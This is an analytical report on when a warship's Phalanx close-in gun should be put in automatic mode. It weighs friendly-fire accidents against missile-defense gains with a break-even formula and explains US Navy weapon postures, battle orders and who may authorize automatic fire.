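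A friend behind the target is in danger because bullets that miss keep going. National Security Journal gives Phalanx an effective range of about 1,500 meters but says its rounds can travel 5,500, so a ship three miles away can be hit by rounds fired at something much closer. The barrel also points almost level, at about the height of another ship's bridge, when the gun fires at a missile skimming the sea or a drone falling into it. The *Missouri* incident illustrates this danger as well as that of mistaken targets. *Jarrett*'s gun fired at chaff with *Missouri* behind it, so a burst at a real missile in the same place might have hit her too.

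None of the software's three tests checks what is behind the target. An operator in manual who knows where the other ships are can wait for a clear shot, so automatic makes this danger somewhat worse. But the operator's advantage is limited, because the gun has to fire toward the missile wherever it comes from, and waiting may lose the ship. Captains can reduce the danger more beforehand, by keeping ships further apart or setting the gun not to fire in certain directions.

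Debris can fall on a ship whatever mode the gun is in. *Antrim* caught fire even though its gun hit the target. If anything, automatic should reduce the danger, because a gun that fires sooner may break up the missile farther away. The three-second delay assumed earlier for an operator in manual would let a missile at Mach 0.9 come about 900 meters closer.

Some accidents have nothing to do with the gun's mode. In May 1994 a Phalanx on the cruiser USS *Lake Erie* fired two rounds while the ship was tied up in Pearl Harbor. Sailors were testing the firing circuit, and earlier inspections had missed live ammunition in the feed mechanism. The rounds apparently landed on an empty hillside.

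Of the five accidents at sea, only *Jarrett*'s is firmly documented as having happened in automatic mode, and it injured nobody. *Cheng Kung*'s may have been automatic, *Yūgiri*'s was probably manual, and the mode is unknown for *El Paso* and *Antrim*. None of them matches what worried Brindel, a friendly warplane on an unrelated flight passing low near a ship in automatic. Both aircraft that a Phalanx shot down were towing targets for the ship that hit them. There appears to be no public report of a close-in gun hitting friends in 2025 or 2026. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the loss of an American jet, but a cruiser's missile shot that jet down in December 2024.

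Five accidents in over forty years, on a weapon fitted to hundreds of ships, are weak evidence for the fear that kept captains from switching the gun to automatic, but they don't show that the danger is negligible.

### Why nobody outside the navies can calculate a rate

A captain needs to know how likely an accident is in each hour that the gun spends in automatic with friends nearby. Estimating this would require a full count of accidents, the number of hours that ships have spent in automatic, and how often friendly aircraft and ships came within range during those hours. Navies do not appear to publish any of these figures.

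Even the count of accidents is incomplete. *U.S. Navy Surface Ship Accidents Since World War II*, the Naval History and Heritage Command's list of accidents that killed people or destroyed ships, omits *Antrim* in 1983 and *Iwo Jima* in 1989, where another ship's gun killed a naval officer. The number of deaths doesn't explain the omissions, since the list includes other accidents that killed one person. It also includes a steam leak on *Iwo Jima* a year later. *Jarrett* and *Yūgiri* would not qualify for the list because everybody survived. Official historians could easily miss a burst that hit nothing, since they missed a fatal shooting.

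A bigger problem is that the number of hours guns have spent in automatic with friends nearby is not public. Suppose, for illustration, that the world's navies have spent 10,000 such hours and had one accident. A captain who expects to spend 100 such hours on a deployment would face a risk of about 1 in 100, which many captains would find alarming. If the true figure were a million hours, the risk would be 1 in 10,000. Both totals are consistent with the public record. Even if the hours were known, one accident would not be enough to estimate the rate precisely. The standard 95 percent interval around one observed event runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 expected events, so the highest plausible rate is some 200 times the lowest.

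Near misses would help in judging the danger, because they are more common than accidents and reveal the same weaknesses, but they rarely become public. TWZ's *Sailors Talk To Phalanx CIWS As It Targets A 737* describes a video in which a Phalanx on an American amphibious ship follows a passing jet with its barrels while the sailors nearby laugh and tell it "no". The gun then lowers its barrels without firing. TWZ thinks the jet was never in real danger, and the gun's mode is unknown. People outside the Navy know about this incident only because someone filmed it and the video was funny. There is no public count of similar incidents, and some may have come much closer to an accident.

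The publicly known accidents also happened in unusual conditions, four of the five during live-fire exercises. An exercise can deliberately put a friendly aircraft in front of a loaded gun and have the crew fire at something just behind it, so it should produce more accidents per hour than an ordinary patrol. But an exercise also has safety rules, a radio link to the pilot and a schedule, and a ship that suddenly comes under attack may have none of these. Even an exact accident rate from exercises would therefore not apply to the Persian Gulf.

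Caution also keeps the number of accidents down. *Stark*'s gun was in standby on a patrol where Iraqi jets flew past every day. *Missouri*'s guns, by Parken's account, were in standby off an enemy coast until a missile was on its way. If captains generally behave like this, guns are rarely in automatic, and mostly when an attack seems likely and the crew is alert. Captains may also avoid automatic most carefully where friendly aircraft are most common, such as near a carrier. They would then be using the mode when it is safest, so a low number of accidents would be weak evidence of what would happen if they used it freely.

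The same lack of data makes it hard to show that the caution is necessary. A gun may never have fired on friends because its software is good or because nobody switches it to automatic, and accident statistics can't distinguish the two. To do that, a navy would need to know how many hours its guns spend in automatic and how many near misses occur. It could collect both figures from its own ships, since the crew has to select the mode and the gun's computer could log each target it would have engaged.

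## When does automatic mode lower the total risk?

A captain has to choose a mode without those figures, but can work out how many seconds each mode leaves for a decision and how likely an attack must be for automatic mode to be safer.

### How much time the crew has

The Iraqi pilot fired his first missile at *Stark* from 22.5 nautical miles (41.7 km) away. According to *USS Stark, On Fire*, the missile accelerated to nearly the speed of sound. It would have taken about 140 seconds to reach the ship at 300 meters a second, or about 155 seconds at the more commonly quoted 600 miles an hour. Both times roughly fit the U.S. Navy chronology, which puts the first hit about two minutes after the launch.

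Phalanx can use only a few seconds of that time. NavWeaps gives its maximum effective range as 1,490 meters, a distance the missile covers in five seconds. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) rates the gun's effectiveness as low inside 500 meters, and the missile gets that close in a little over three seconds. The table combines these limits with the detection, lock-on and firing ranges from Naval Gazing.

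| Point in the missile's flight | Distance from the ship | Time to impact at 300 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at *Stark* | 41.7 km | 139 s |
| Phalanx detects the missile | 5.5 km | 18 s |
| Tracking radar locks on | 4.2 km | 14 s |
| Gun opens fire | 1.8 km | 6 s |
| Maximum effective range | 1.5 km | 5 s |
| Effectiveness becomes low | 0.5 km | 1.7 s |

In automatic mode, the gun takes about 3 seconds to react to a new target, and it has 12 seconds between detecting the missile and opening fire. Early guns took up to half a second more to bring their barrels to full speed.

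In manual mode, the operator has the same twelve seconds to realize that a missile is coming. An operator who realizes it in that time will be ready when the "recommend fire" indication appears, and the gun may lose almost no firing time. But the operator has to be at the panel, believe the display and already have permission to fire.

From standby, someone must first notice the missile and report it to the TAO, who must decide to change the mode and give the order. The gun must then find its target. There appears to be no published figure for how long Phalanx takes to come out of standby. If noticing takes ten seconds, reporting five, deciding ten and switching five, and the gun then needs its three, the missile flies about 10 km in those 33 seconds. The crew would therefore have to start responding when it was nearly 12 km away, which is more than twice the distance at which Phalanx would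 detect it, by the figures in the table.

Those times are short for an unprepared crew. On *Stark*, the TAO took about two minutes to notice the jet's turn, and a sailor needed about 45 seconds to arm the chaff launchers. According to a Pentagon chronology in the Los Angeles Times (1987), the ship's two radio warnings were 37 seconds apart, and the crew locked a fire-control radar on to the jet only about five seconds before the first hit, when the missile was already at the edge of the gun's effective range.

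The crew's speed therefore matters less than which event they react to. Reacting to the jet's turn would have given them about four minutes. Reacting to the launch would have given them 140 seconds, which is still enough for a drilled team. Waiting until Phalanx could detect a missile would have left them 18 seconds, and only a gun already in automatic or manual could have fired in that time.

Faster missiles leave no time for manual firing. Goalkeeper is a Dutch-built 30 mm close-in gun that works much like Phalanx. Seaforces Online's *Goalkeeper CIWS* reports that it takes 5.5 seconds from automatic detection to kill against a Mach 2 missile, opening fire at 1,500 meters and finishing at 300. The missile, traveling at about 680 meters a second, covers that distance in less than two seconds. If an operator took three seconds to approve the shot once the missile came into range, the missile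 would hit the ship before the gun fired a round. Missiles may also arrive together. According to NavWeaps, Goalkeeper can probably handle two pairs of sea-skimming missiles as little as five seconds apart, and no operator could sensibly approve each of those engagements in turn.

### A break-even rule

Speed is worth something only if an attack comes, while the risk to friends is there every day. Sheridan and Parasuraman's *Human versus automation in responding to failures* describes a way to make this kind of choice. To decide whether a person or a machine should detect a failure, one estimates how often each would miss a real failure and how often each would raise a false alarm. One then weighs these errors by their costs and by how likely a failure is in the first place. Applied to the gun, and counting only lives, the same reasoning makes automatic the better mode when

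**q × g × S > f × w × F**

where

- q is the chance of an attack per day,
- g is how much automatic mode lowers the chance of a hit in an attack,
- S is the number of lives at stake aboard,
- f is the number of friendly aircraft that pass each day,
- w is the chance that the gun wrongly engages any one of them,
- F is the number of lives lost if it does.

The first product is the average number of lives that automatic mode saves per day, and the second is the average number of deaths it causes per day. Strictly, w is the extra chance of a wrong engagement compared with the mode the crew would otherwise use, because an operator in manual mode can also shoot at a friend.

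Suppose, using invented values, that automatic mode lowers the chance of a hit from 80 percent to 30, so g is 0.5, and that a hit kills 37 people, as on *Stark*. Ten friendly aircraft pass each day, each with a crew of two, and the gun wrongly engages one in a thousand. Automatic mode then kills an average of 10 × 0.001 × 2 = 0.02 friendly aircrew a day and saves an average of 0.5 × 37 = 18.5 lives per attack. The expected losses and savings are equal when the chance of attack is 0.02 / 18.5 per day, or about 1 in 925 days. A captain should leave the gun in automatic only if he or she thinks an attack is more likely than that.

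If the aircraft are airliners with 290 people aboard, the number who died when *Vincennes* shot one down, the expected loss from automatic mode is 2.9 lives a day. Automatic mode then lowers the total risk only if the chance of attack on a given day is above about 1 in 6, and few ships outside a major battle face a risk close to that.

The airliner result assumes that ten airliners a day fly within reach of a gun with an effective range of 1.5 km. Airliners at cruising height are far out of reach, so the result is less alarming than it looks. A more realistic mixture might be ten military aircraft a day and one low airliner every hundred days, which moves the threshold only from 1 in 925 days to about 1 in 810. Near a busy coastal airport, airliners would make up most of the sum, and the captain would have good reason to keep the gun out of automatic.

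### What evidence there is for the numbers

The best source for S and g is *An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles*, a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant (Schulte, 1994). It collects the known anti-ship missile attacks from 1967 to 1992. Its death tolls for ships hit by missiles include 12 on the *Atlantic Conveyor*, 13 on HMS *Glamorgan* and 47 on *Eilat*, so 37 is on the high side but reasonable. With 12 deaths the threshold would be 1 in 300 days, and with 47 it would be about 1 in 1,175 days.

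The value of 0.5 for g is harder to justify. Schulte separated warships that tried to defend themselves from those that could have but did not, because of surprise, inattention or broken equipment. Missiles hit 68 percent of the time against ships that did nothing and 26 percent against ships that defended themselves, a difference of 0.42. From the sinking of HMS *Sheffield* in 1982 onward, the rates were 63 and 45 percent, a difference of only 0.18.

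Even 0.18 may be too high. In Schulte's account, the crew and escorts of the *Atlantic Conveyor* fired at the missiles, which makes it a defended ship, but his tables count it among the ships that did nothing. Moving its two hits to the defended group reduces the difference since 1982 to 0.10. Because reclassifying one ship changes the difference this much, it can't be estimated precisely from these data.

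The data also mostly reflect defenses other than guns. Decoys, jamming and maneuver defeated nearly all the missiles that failed against defended ships, and Schulte found only one confirmed case of a ship shooting down a missile, by HMS *Gloucester* in 1991. The figures measure how much a ship gains by defending itself by any means, and Phalanx contributes only part of that gain.

The Center for Maritime Strategy applied Schulte's categories to more recent attacks, from 2006 to 2023, and found that every missile hit when the ship could have defended itself but did not, and none hit when the ship did. Taken literally, that would make g equal to 1, but the Center warns that there have been too few engagements since 1994 for firm conclusions.

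The gun also has to be working. NavWeaps cites a Navy database in which Phalanx was available between 72 and 81 percent of the time in the late 1990s. If the gun works three-quarters of the time, it must cut the chance of a hit by 0.67 when it is working to reach a g of 0.5. That is a large reduction to expect from a weapon with three to five seconds to fire. A g between 0.1 and 0.4 seems more plausible, and would put the threshold between about 1 in 185 and 1 in 740 days.

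The invented value of w probably errs in the other direction. With ten passes a day, a chance of one in a thousand means that the gun shoots at a friend about once every hundred days. If the world's navies had spent even 1,000 gun-days in automatic with that much friendly traffic, they should have had about ten such accidents, but no such accident involving an ordinary flight is publicly known. The actual number of gun-days is not public, so this is only suggestive. If w were one in ten thousand, the original threshold would move to 1 in 9,250 days.

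The Gulf in 1987 gives a rough estimate of q. Vlahos, in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, counts nine months of Iraqi raids before an American warship was hit. Assume that the US Navy kept six warships in the Gulf throughout. That is one attack in about 1,600 ship-days, or a daily chance of 1 in 1,600 for each ship. At that rate, by the original example, a captain should have kept the gun out of automatic. But a single attack is consistent with a daily chance anywhere from about 1 in 290 to less than 1 in 50,000, so a captain could have defended either choice.

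### The value of waiting for a warning

In practice a crew can leave the gun in manual or standby and switch to automatic when an attack looks likely, though the calculation so far has assumed one fixed mode. If they switch in time in 90 percent of attacks, standing automatic helps only in the other 10 percent. Its benefit falls tenfold, from 18.5 lives per attack to 1.85, while friends remain at risk all day. The attack rate needed to justify it therefore rises from one attack in 925 days to about one in 92. A captain who trusts the crew to recognize an attack can reasonably refuse standing automatic in waters where attacks are up to ten times as likely as the old threshold.

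The warning need not be very reliable to justify the switch. Suppose a jet turns toward the ship. If it is friendly and comes within range, automatic mode causes 0.001 × 2 = 0.002 deaths on average. If it is hostile and fires, automatic mode saves 18.5 lives. Switching lowers the expected number of deaths if there is more than about a 1 in 9,250 chance that the jet will attack.

Vlahos counts 330 Iraqi missions before *Stark*. Even if only one in 330 would end in an attack on an American warship, the risk was nearly 30 times the threshold. A jet heading straight for the ship on an attack profile must have been more dangerous than the average mission. Vlahos thinks the TAO should have put Phalanx in automatic as soon as the jet turned toward *Stark*, and on these numbers he is clearly right. He would be right even if g were much smaller, since a g of 0.1 would put the threshold at 1 in 1,850,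 still well below 1 in 330.

Each false alarm puts friends at risk, because it switches the gun to automatic while they are nearby. Suppose, again for illustration, that warnings of all kinds keep the gun in automatic for 5 percent of the time. The captain can compare three policies: never using automatic, switching to it on warning, and keeping the gun in it at all times. The table uses the values of the first example and gives the daily chance of attack above which each change of policy lowers the total risk.

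| Attacks in which the crew switches in time | Switching on warning beats never switching above | Standing automatic beats switching on warning above |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 16,650 days | 1 in 97 days |
| 50% | 1 in 9,250 days | 1 in 487 days |
| 10% | 1 in 1,850 days | 1 in 876 days |

With a reliable crew, switching the gun to automatic on warning is the best policy if attacks come anywhere from once in 45 years to once every few months. With an unreliable crew, it is best for very few attack rates, and the captain is left to choose between always keeping the gun in automatic and never doing so. *Stark* relied on switching on warning, which suits a reliable crew, but its watch did not act on the warnings in time.

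### How often crews act in time

By Schulte's count, 38 of the 62 missiles fired at warships outside the Arab-Israeli War of 1973 met no defense. The share across all 159 missiles he counted is lower, about a quarter, because the other 97 were fired in that war and all met a defense. In that war, missile boats hunted each other and every crew expected to be shot at.

Some of those 38 missiles are poor comparisons for a frigate on patrol. Coalition helicopters fired 14 at small Iraqi boats in 1991, and the carrier USS *Saratoga* accidentally launched two at a Turkish destroyer, whose crew had no reason to expect them. Without these, 22 of 46 missiles, nearly half, met no defense. These are counts of missiles, not ships, and Schulte credits a ship with defending itself even if it only launched chaff. Still, for a crew not already fighting, 50 percent looks like a better guess than 90.

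A captain is likely to overestimate the chance that the crew will have the gun ready in time. Drills measure how fast a crew reacts when it knows a drill is coming, and a quiet patrol gives almost no feedback, because a crew that would miss an attack looks the same as one that would catch it until somebody fires. The captain could learn more from unannounced tests with the ordinary watch at the panels. If the crew had the gun ready in time in nine tests out of ten, the case for waiting to switch to automatic would be strong.

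### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts only deaths, but governments also care about other things. Vlahos writes that the American command in the Gulf had two main worries before the attack, mines and "political incidents". Shooting down an Iraqi jet would have been a serious political incident. The rule can include this harm by raising F. To move the threshold from 1 in 925 days to 1 in 92, a government would have to consider the diplomatic damage as bad as 18 more deaths, and it is easy to imagine one that did. An attack on an American ship also does political damage, which counts in favor of automatic mode.

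The multiplication also treats errors as independent, but many will occur together. If a technician sets the minimum speed wrongly, the gun may endanger every jet that flies past that day, and a navy could lose several aircraft before anyone corrected the setting. The average w could still be the same as if the errors were spread evenly over time. Ships with the same software may share the same fault. More friendly aircraft are also likely to be in the air during an attack, since some will have taken off to stop it, so f tends to be highest when the captain most wants automatic mode.

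Failures on the ship can also occur together. A ship whose watch misses a warning may also have neglected its maintenance, as *Stark* had. Under the rule, such a ship would keep its gun in automatic because its crew cannot be trusted to switch in time. But its gun is also less likely to hit anything, so the ship would gain less from automatic than calculated.

Blame may affect the choice more than any of these numbers. If a gun in automatic kills two friendly aviators, investigators can trace their deaths to the captain's order. But if an enemy missile hits a ship whose gun was in manual, nobody can prove that automatic would have stopped it. A captain who wants to protect his or her career will therefore give F more weight than S, even though the sailors aboard are the captain's own. The Navy punished *Stark*'s captain and TAO over readiness in general, which gave other captains little reason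 to prefer automatic to an alert watch in manual.

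## Who may order automatic mode, and when?

The captain decides whether to use automatic mode, subject to a superior commander's orders on how ready the ship's weapons must be. The captain gives the crew written instructions on how to fight, the TAO acts on them when the captain is elsewhere, and a sailor at the remote panel selects the mode. No public document appears to state outright who on an American warship may order Phalanx into automatic, so outsiders have to piece the answer together from training material, regulations and glossaries.

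The most useful source is a set of slides from the US Navy's Surface Warfare Officers School, evidently written for officers about to take command of a ship. The slides explain a 1994 tactical note on weapon postures, the standing orders on how close to firing a crew keeps each weapon. They are undated but must be from 1995 or later, because they mention the Fifth Fleet, which the Navy re-established that year to command its ships in and around the Persian Gulf.

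### The accident behind the postures

The postures stem from an accident with a different weapon. During a NATO exercise in the Aegean around midnight on 1 October 1992, the American carrier USS *Saratoga* fired two live Sea Sparrows, short-range air defense missiles, at the Turkish destroyer *Muavenet* about three miles away. All attacks in the exercise were supposed to be simulated. The missiles killed five Turkish sailors, including the captain, and injured at least 13. In *Aketepe v. United States* (1996), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida held that the launch was neither deliberate nor caused by equipment failure.

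The cause was a misunderstanding, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit in *Aktepe v. United States* (1997), as quoted in the blog post *Lest We Forget* (2009). During the drill, the operator of the target acquisition system gave the command "arm and tune", which the sailors at the missile consoles took as an order to arm the missiles for a real firing. Because the crew had no standard terminology, the officers supervising the drill did not realize this. Pentagon sources told the Los Angeles Times, in *Confusion Sparked Attack by Saratoga, Defense Sources Say*, that the drill had woken the crew at midnight and that at least some of them thought the ship really was under attack.

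No computer chose *Muavenet* as a target, so a rule restricting automatic mode would not have prevented the accident. Two days later, Admiral Kelso, who had disciplined *Stark*'s captain in 1987 and now headed the Navy, suspended use of the Sea Sparrow and ordered a review. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Navy Restricts Missile System* (1992), crews had to remove certain components needed for firing, but operational commanders could exempt ships that needed the missile to defend themselves. Officials told the Los Angeles Times, in *Navy Halts Missile Use in Wake of Turkish Deaths*, that *Saratoga* would probably get a waiver if it went to help enforce the no-fly zone over Bosnia.

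The postures turned this emergency measure into a standing system. The U.S. Navy's *Weapon Systems Postures Purpose*, one of the school's slides, gives the *Saratoga* accident as the reason for the guidance. The Navy first issued this guidance as "Fire Breaks".

### Three postures and a fourth setting

The table summarizes three of the slides, the U.S. Navy's *Weapon Posture 3*, *Weapon Posture 2* and *Weapon Posture 1*. A firing device is a mechanical or electrical part that the weapon needs in order to fire.

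| Posture | Firing devices | Time to make the weapon ready | Meant for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Removed and in the captain's custody, with ammunition locked away | Possibly several hours | Home port and nearby American waters |
| 2 | Not installed, but held by authorized crew members, with ammunition in ready magazines | Possibly several minutes | Routine steaming on deployment |
| 1 | Installed | Minimal action by the watch | Exercise firings, or when operational commanders direct |

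A captain in posture 2 has to act on intelligence about the area, hours or days before an attack. If a crew needed "several minutes" just to install a part, that might use up all the time *Stark*'s crew had after the jet turned, before anyone could choose between manual and automatic.

The Fifth Fleet evidently accepted this reasoning. According to the U.S. Navy's *Battle Group Operations*, the fleet kept its anti-aircraft and anti-ship weapons in posture 1 but its anti-submarine weapons in posture 2. The slide doesn't explain the difference, but a likely reason is that missiles in the Gulf could arrive within minutes of the first sign of trouble, while a submarine attack was much less probable there.

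Posture 1 appears to allow automatic fire, since a ship's fire control systems may then be in "auto track/auto engage at command discretion". But according to the instructor's notes on the same slide, no weapon can be fired from posture 3, 2 or 1 until an operator moves the system into "a more tactical mode". A Phalanx in automatic needs no further operator action to fire, so the two statements cannot both be literally true of it.

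Most likely, posture 1 limits how far the crew may prepare, and the captain decides how far to go within that limit. The gun has its firing devices and the captain may allow automatic mode, but someone still has to select it. That selection would be the operator action in the notes, and once the operator makes it, the gun has in effect left posture 1. The instructor may instead have been thinking of missiles. For some of them, "auto engage" may mean that the computer assigns a weapon to a target while a person still presses the firing key. The slides refer students to page 2-19 of the tactical note, which covers close-in guns and would probably settle the question, but the note does not appear to be public.

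Under either explanation, a fleet commander who orders posture 1 has not ordered automatic mode. "Command discretion" apparently means the captain's discretion, because the slide uses "operational commanders" for officers above the ship.

To remove the ambiguity, the school recommended the U.S. Navy's *Ship Systems Configuration*, in which captains are to choose among four settings, "three", "two", "one" and "tactical", after considering the local threat, current intelligence and what their own ship can and cannot do. Adding "tactical", for heightened readiness, allows "one" to mean that a weapon is ready for the crew to switch on and "tactical" to mean that they have switched it on. But the 1994 note did not include this advice, and some ships still tied their weapons to the warning state. The system also leaves the captain to choose between manual and automatic, because a Phalanx in either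 mode could count as "tactical".

The postures cover only weapons, and the same slide recommends a separate order for sensors. That gap would have mattered on *Stark*, where an operator had switched off the audible missile alarm on the ship's radar-warning receiver, because no weapon posture would have required him to turn it back on.

### Do the postures make a ship safer?

*Weapon Postures & ROE*, from the U.S. Navy's training for captains, calls the postures a prudent step in most operating environments but says they "may impede ability to defend own ship".

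There is little public evidence that the postures reduce accidents. The notes on their purpose mention over 15 major weapons-related accidents or incidents in the fleet since the system began. That number is weak evidence either that captains still need to be careful or that the postures don't work, because the notes don't list the accidents, specify the exact period or give a figure for the years before the system. Some of the accidents may also have happened on ships that ignored their posture.

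The postures should work best against accidents in port and on quiet passages, where a ship loses almost nothing by taking hours to get ready. Posture 3 seems designed for cases like that of the Phalanx that fired two rounds in Pearl Harbor in May 1994. The postures do much less against the accident Brindel feared. A ship that expects missiles will be in posture 1 or beyond it, with the firing devices installed, so the safety of friendly forces depends on the gun's mode and the crew's judgment. According to the U.S. Navy's *Weapon System Postures*, the restrictions are mainly for peacetime, and a fleet on heightened alert will probably move out of them altogether.

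### What a superior can order

The captain answers to a group commander, who directs several ships, and a fleet commander, who directs all the American ships in a region. They send standing instructions by message, both on general policy and on particular kinds of warfare such as air defense. The rules of engagement also come from higher command.

Postures let group commanders order every ship in the group into what the slides call a "KNOWN" state of weapons readiness, whatever the ship's readiness condition or warning state. Before postures, a commander who set warning state yellow might have had one ship with its guns ready and another with its guns off.

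A captain who thinks the posture is too low for the threat may raise it. The slide on the rules of engagement states that the postures do not take away the captain's right of self-defense. According to its notes, the captain must move to a higher state of readiness when the ship needs protection, and must keep the immediate superior informed.

*Transition Between Weapon Postures*, a set of U.S. Navy slides, describes two ways for captains to change posture. It says they should tell their commanders how long their ship needs to make the change, and should ask for a different posture if the threat or the ship's circumstances call for it. Asking first suits a captain with a day to spare, but one with only five minutes can raise the posture and report it afterward. The notes add that no superior had ever overruled a captain who increased readiness in a threatening environment. This should reassure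 captains, but it is an instructor's claim about a system that was then only a few years old. It also doesn't account for captains who never tried to raise their posture, perhaps because they expected a refusal.

A superior may also order a ship to stop firing, but is unlikely to do so in time. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two friendly jets within about a minute, hitting one. Somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the battle watch captain on the strike group's staff gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. Investigators judged the cruiser captain's decision to fire neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" on the information he had, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps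 from Truman CSG* (2025). In *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command also blamed a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser. The Navy uses that term for subordinates speaking up when a senior officer is making a mistake.

*Gettysburg* fired long-range missiles, which gave everyone more time than a close-in gun would. Phalanx opens fire about 12 seconds after it detects a subsonic missile, which is too little time for anyone on another ship to understand what is happening and stop it. A superior therefore has to limit the danger beforehand, by setting the posture, keeping ships apart and making sure each one knows where friendly aircraft are. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, conceded that he had failed in this wider task. He wrote that he had not properly assessed the total risk that had built up in the strike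 group, whose IFF equipment and data links had been failing for weeks.

### The captain's battle orders

Battle orders are the captain's written instructions on how to fight the ship. Navy Regulations require little on this subject. The U.S. Navy's *Directed by Navy Regs* quotes them as saying that a captain should, "if possible", tell the officers his plans before going into action. In the late 1980s, according to the U.S. Navy's slides, some captains had no battle orders, some had a single page on their philosophy, and others had a book-length document. After the attack on *Stark*, the Navy's leaders put more emphasis on battle orders, and a naval warfare publication, NWP 60, directed captains to draft them in a common format.

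The gun's mode belongs in these orders. The U.S. Navy's *Battle Orders* lists, among the minimum contents, the captain's philosophy for fighting the ship, the selection of equipment modes and the factors that dictate a change in readiness. *Battle Orders Required Contents* adds the captain's daily combat intentions, meaning his estimate of the situation and the specific actions he wants. The instructor expected watch teams to concentrate most on that estimate. If *Stark*'s officers had read such an estimate on the evening of 17 May, it could at least have settled whether the ship was at white or yellow.

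The orders also determine how much the TAO may do alone. According to the U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training*, captains usually give their TAOs authority to release weapons, though a captain may keep some or all of it. The slides include a question for future captains about how much latitude they will give the TAO. A TAO with authority to fire a long-range missile at an aircraft would presumably also have authority to switch a gun to automatic against a missile. But the TAO doesn't choose the target in automatic mode, as he or she does when firing a missile, so a careful captain would mention automatic mode by name in the orders.

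The captain could keep the decision, let the TAO order automatic mode only in listed circumstances, or leave it entirely to the TAO's judgment. By the earlier estimate, a crew starting from standby must begin when a subsonic missile is nearly 12 km away. If the crew must also spend 30 seconds reaching and convincing the captain, it must begin when the missile is about 21 km away. *Stark*'s first missile was launched from far enough away to allow this, but the captain has to answer in time, and Brindel did not answer.

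Leaving everything to the TAO avoids that delay, but ships have several TAOs, and one may be much quicker than another to switch to automatic when friendly aircraft are nearby. The middle course seems best for most ships. It lets captains decide, while they have time to think, which signs of attack justify the risk to friends, and it gives TAOs clear criteria to act on. It also protects TAOs, who can point to the written order if the gun hits a friend.

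Below the TAO, the weapons control officer passes on the order and the gun operator selects the mode. No public source gives the operator authority to choose automatic alone. Asking permission to hold fire, however, would take too long, so every ship needs a rule on who may stop the gun. It would be sensible to let anyone at the panel who sees a mistake stop the gun at once.

The U.S. Navy's *Fighting Notebook* recommends keeping aids with the battle orders, including a summary of the rules of engagement, timelines for each threat, the watch list and a checklist for reconfiguring equipment. The checklist would help a tired watch follow the steps for changing the mode in the right order. The watch list matters too, because no one noticed that *Stark*'s gun operator was absent.

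Few people outside the ship may read the captain's written orders for the gun. According to the U.S. Navy's *Battle Orders: Who Evaluates Them?*, the school reviews a future captain's draft battle orders, and a training organization later checks that the ship has battle orders and fights by them. The group commander may read them, but had not always done so. Two frigates in the same group, both in posture 1, could therefore have had different rules for automatic mode without the group commander knowing.

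### Weapons free, tight and hold

An air defense commander can also give a weapon control order, which limits the targets a ship may fire at. The U.S. Navy's *NTRP 1-02* (2011), a glossary dated April of that year, defines three:

- **Weapons free:** crews may fire at any target they have not positively recognized as friendly.
- **Weapons tight:** crews may fire only at targets they have recognized as hostile.
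- **Weapons hold:** crews may fire only in self-defense or in response to a formal order.

"Weapons hold", a standing restriction that still allows self-defense, is easy to confuse with "hold fire", which stops or prevents a particular engagement.

These orders assume that somebody has identified the target. Phalanx does not identify targets itself, so in automatic it treats them the same way under all three orders. A friendly jet flying low and fast can pass the gun's tests for a missile, which weakens the argument a captain might make under weapons tight that anything passing them has shown itself to be hostile. Under weapons hold, the most restrictive order, there is still a case for automatic, because Phalanx fires only at objects that could hit the ship and so nearly always fires in self-defense. The captain therefore has to order the gun's mode separately.

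People can also get the identification wrong. The two jets that *Gettysburg* fired at had initially appeared in its system as "unknown", and the crew later mistook one of the tracks for an anti-ship missile. A crew may fire at an unknown jet under weapons free, and once this crew believed the track was a missile, weapons tight would have allowed them to fire at it as well.

### Pre-planned responses

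The instructor's notes on battle orders recommend engagement criteria or pre-planned responses for a ship that must go quickly from peace to combat. A pre-planned response is a set of actions the captain has approved in advance for a particular threat. When the threat appears, the TAO gives one short command and each member of the watch already knows what to do. For an incoming missile, the watch might launch chaff, switch Phalanx to automatic, call the captain and turn the ship so that the gun can bear, all at the same time.

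On *Stark*, turning the ship, launching chaff and preparing the weapons console all depended on someone thinking of them. But a pre-planned response still needs a person to recognize the threat, and *Stark*'s tactical action officer was slow to notice even the jet's turn.

NATO navies also have pre-planned reactions to various maritime threats, which the 2011 glossary lists under the NATO term "ZIPPO plan". Another NATO term, "watch zone", means the sector in which a ship must make sure that no air attack goes unopposed, unless the air defense commander's instructions override this. An allied ship thus has the same basic arrangement as an American one, with local responsibility for defense and a commander who can restrict it. The glossary does not give the contents of the plans, and neither the British navy nor any other NATO navy appears to have published its rules for putting a close-in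 gun in automatic.

American orders in 2026 are just as hard to establish. The Navy may have renamed the postures, changed what they permit or dropped them. Even if it kept them, the current posture in each region, the rules of engagement and each ship's battle orders would be secret. The public record shows how the Navy taught captains to arrange this authority after 1994, and the *Gettysburg* findings show that a captain was still held responsible for his ship's fire thirty years later.

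### A frigate on its way to the Gulf

In an invented example, an American frigate with one Phalanx sails from its home port to the Persian Gulf under the rules in the slides, with the school's "tactical" setting added. Under the captain's battle orders, if an unidentified aircraft turns toward the ship within 40 nautical miles, the TAO is to put Phalanx in automatic, unless friendly aircraft are close by, and then call the captain.

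| Situation | Order | Who gives it | State of the gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving home port | Weapon posture 3 | Group commander | Firing devices in the captain's custody |
| Crossing the ocean | Weapon posture 2 | Group commander | Firing devices at hand but not installed |
| The day before entering the Gulf | Weapon posture 1 | Fleet commander | Firing devices installed |
| Entering the Gulf | Weapons tight | Air defense commander | No change |
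| Entering the Gulf | Phalanx to manual | Captain | Tracks targets and recommends fire |
| A jet turns toward the ship at 32 miles | "Tactical", Phalanx to automatic | TAO, under the battle orders | Fires at any track that meets its criteria |
| The ship's receiver detects a missile's radar | Pre-planned response to a missile | TAO | Still in automatic, now with a clear field of fire |
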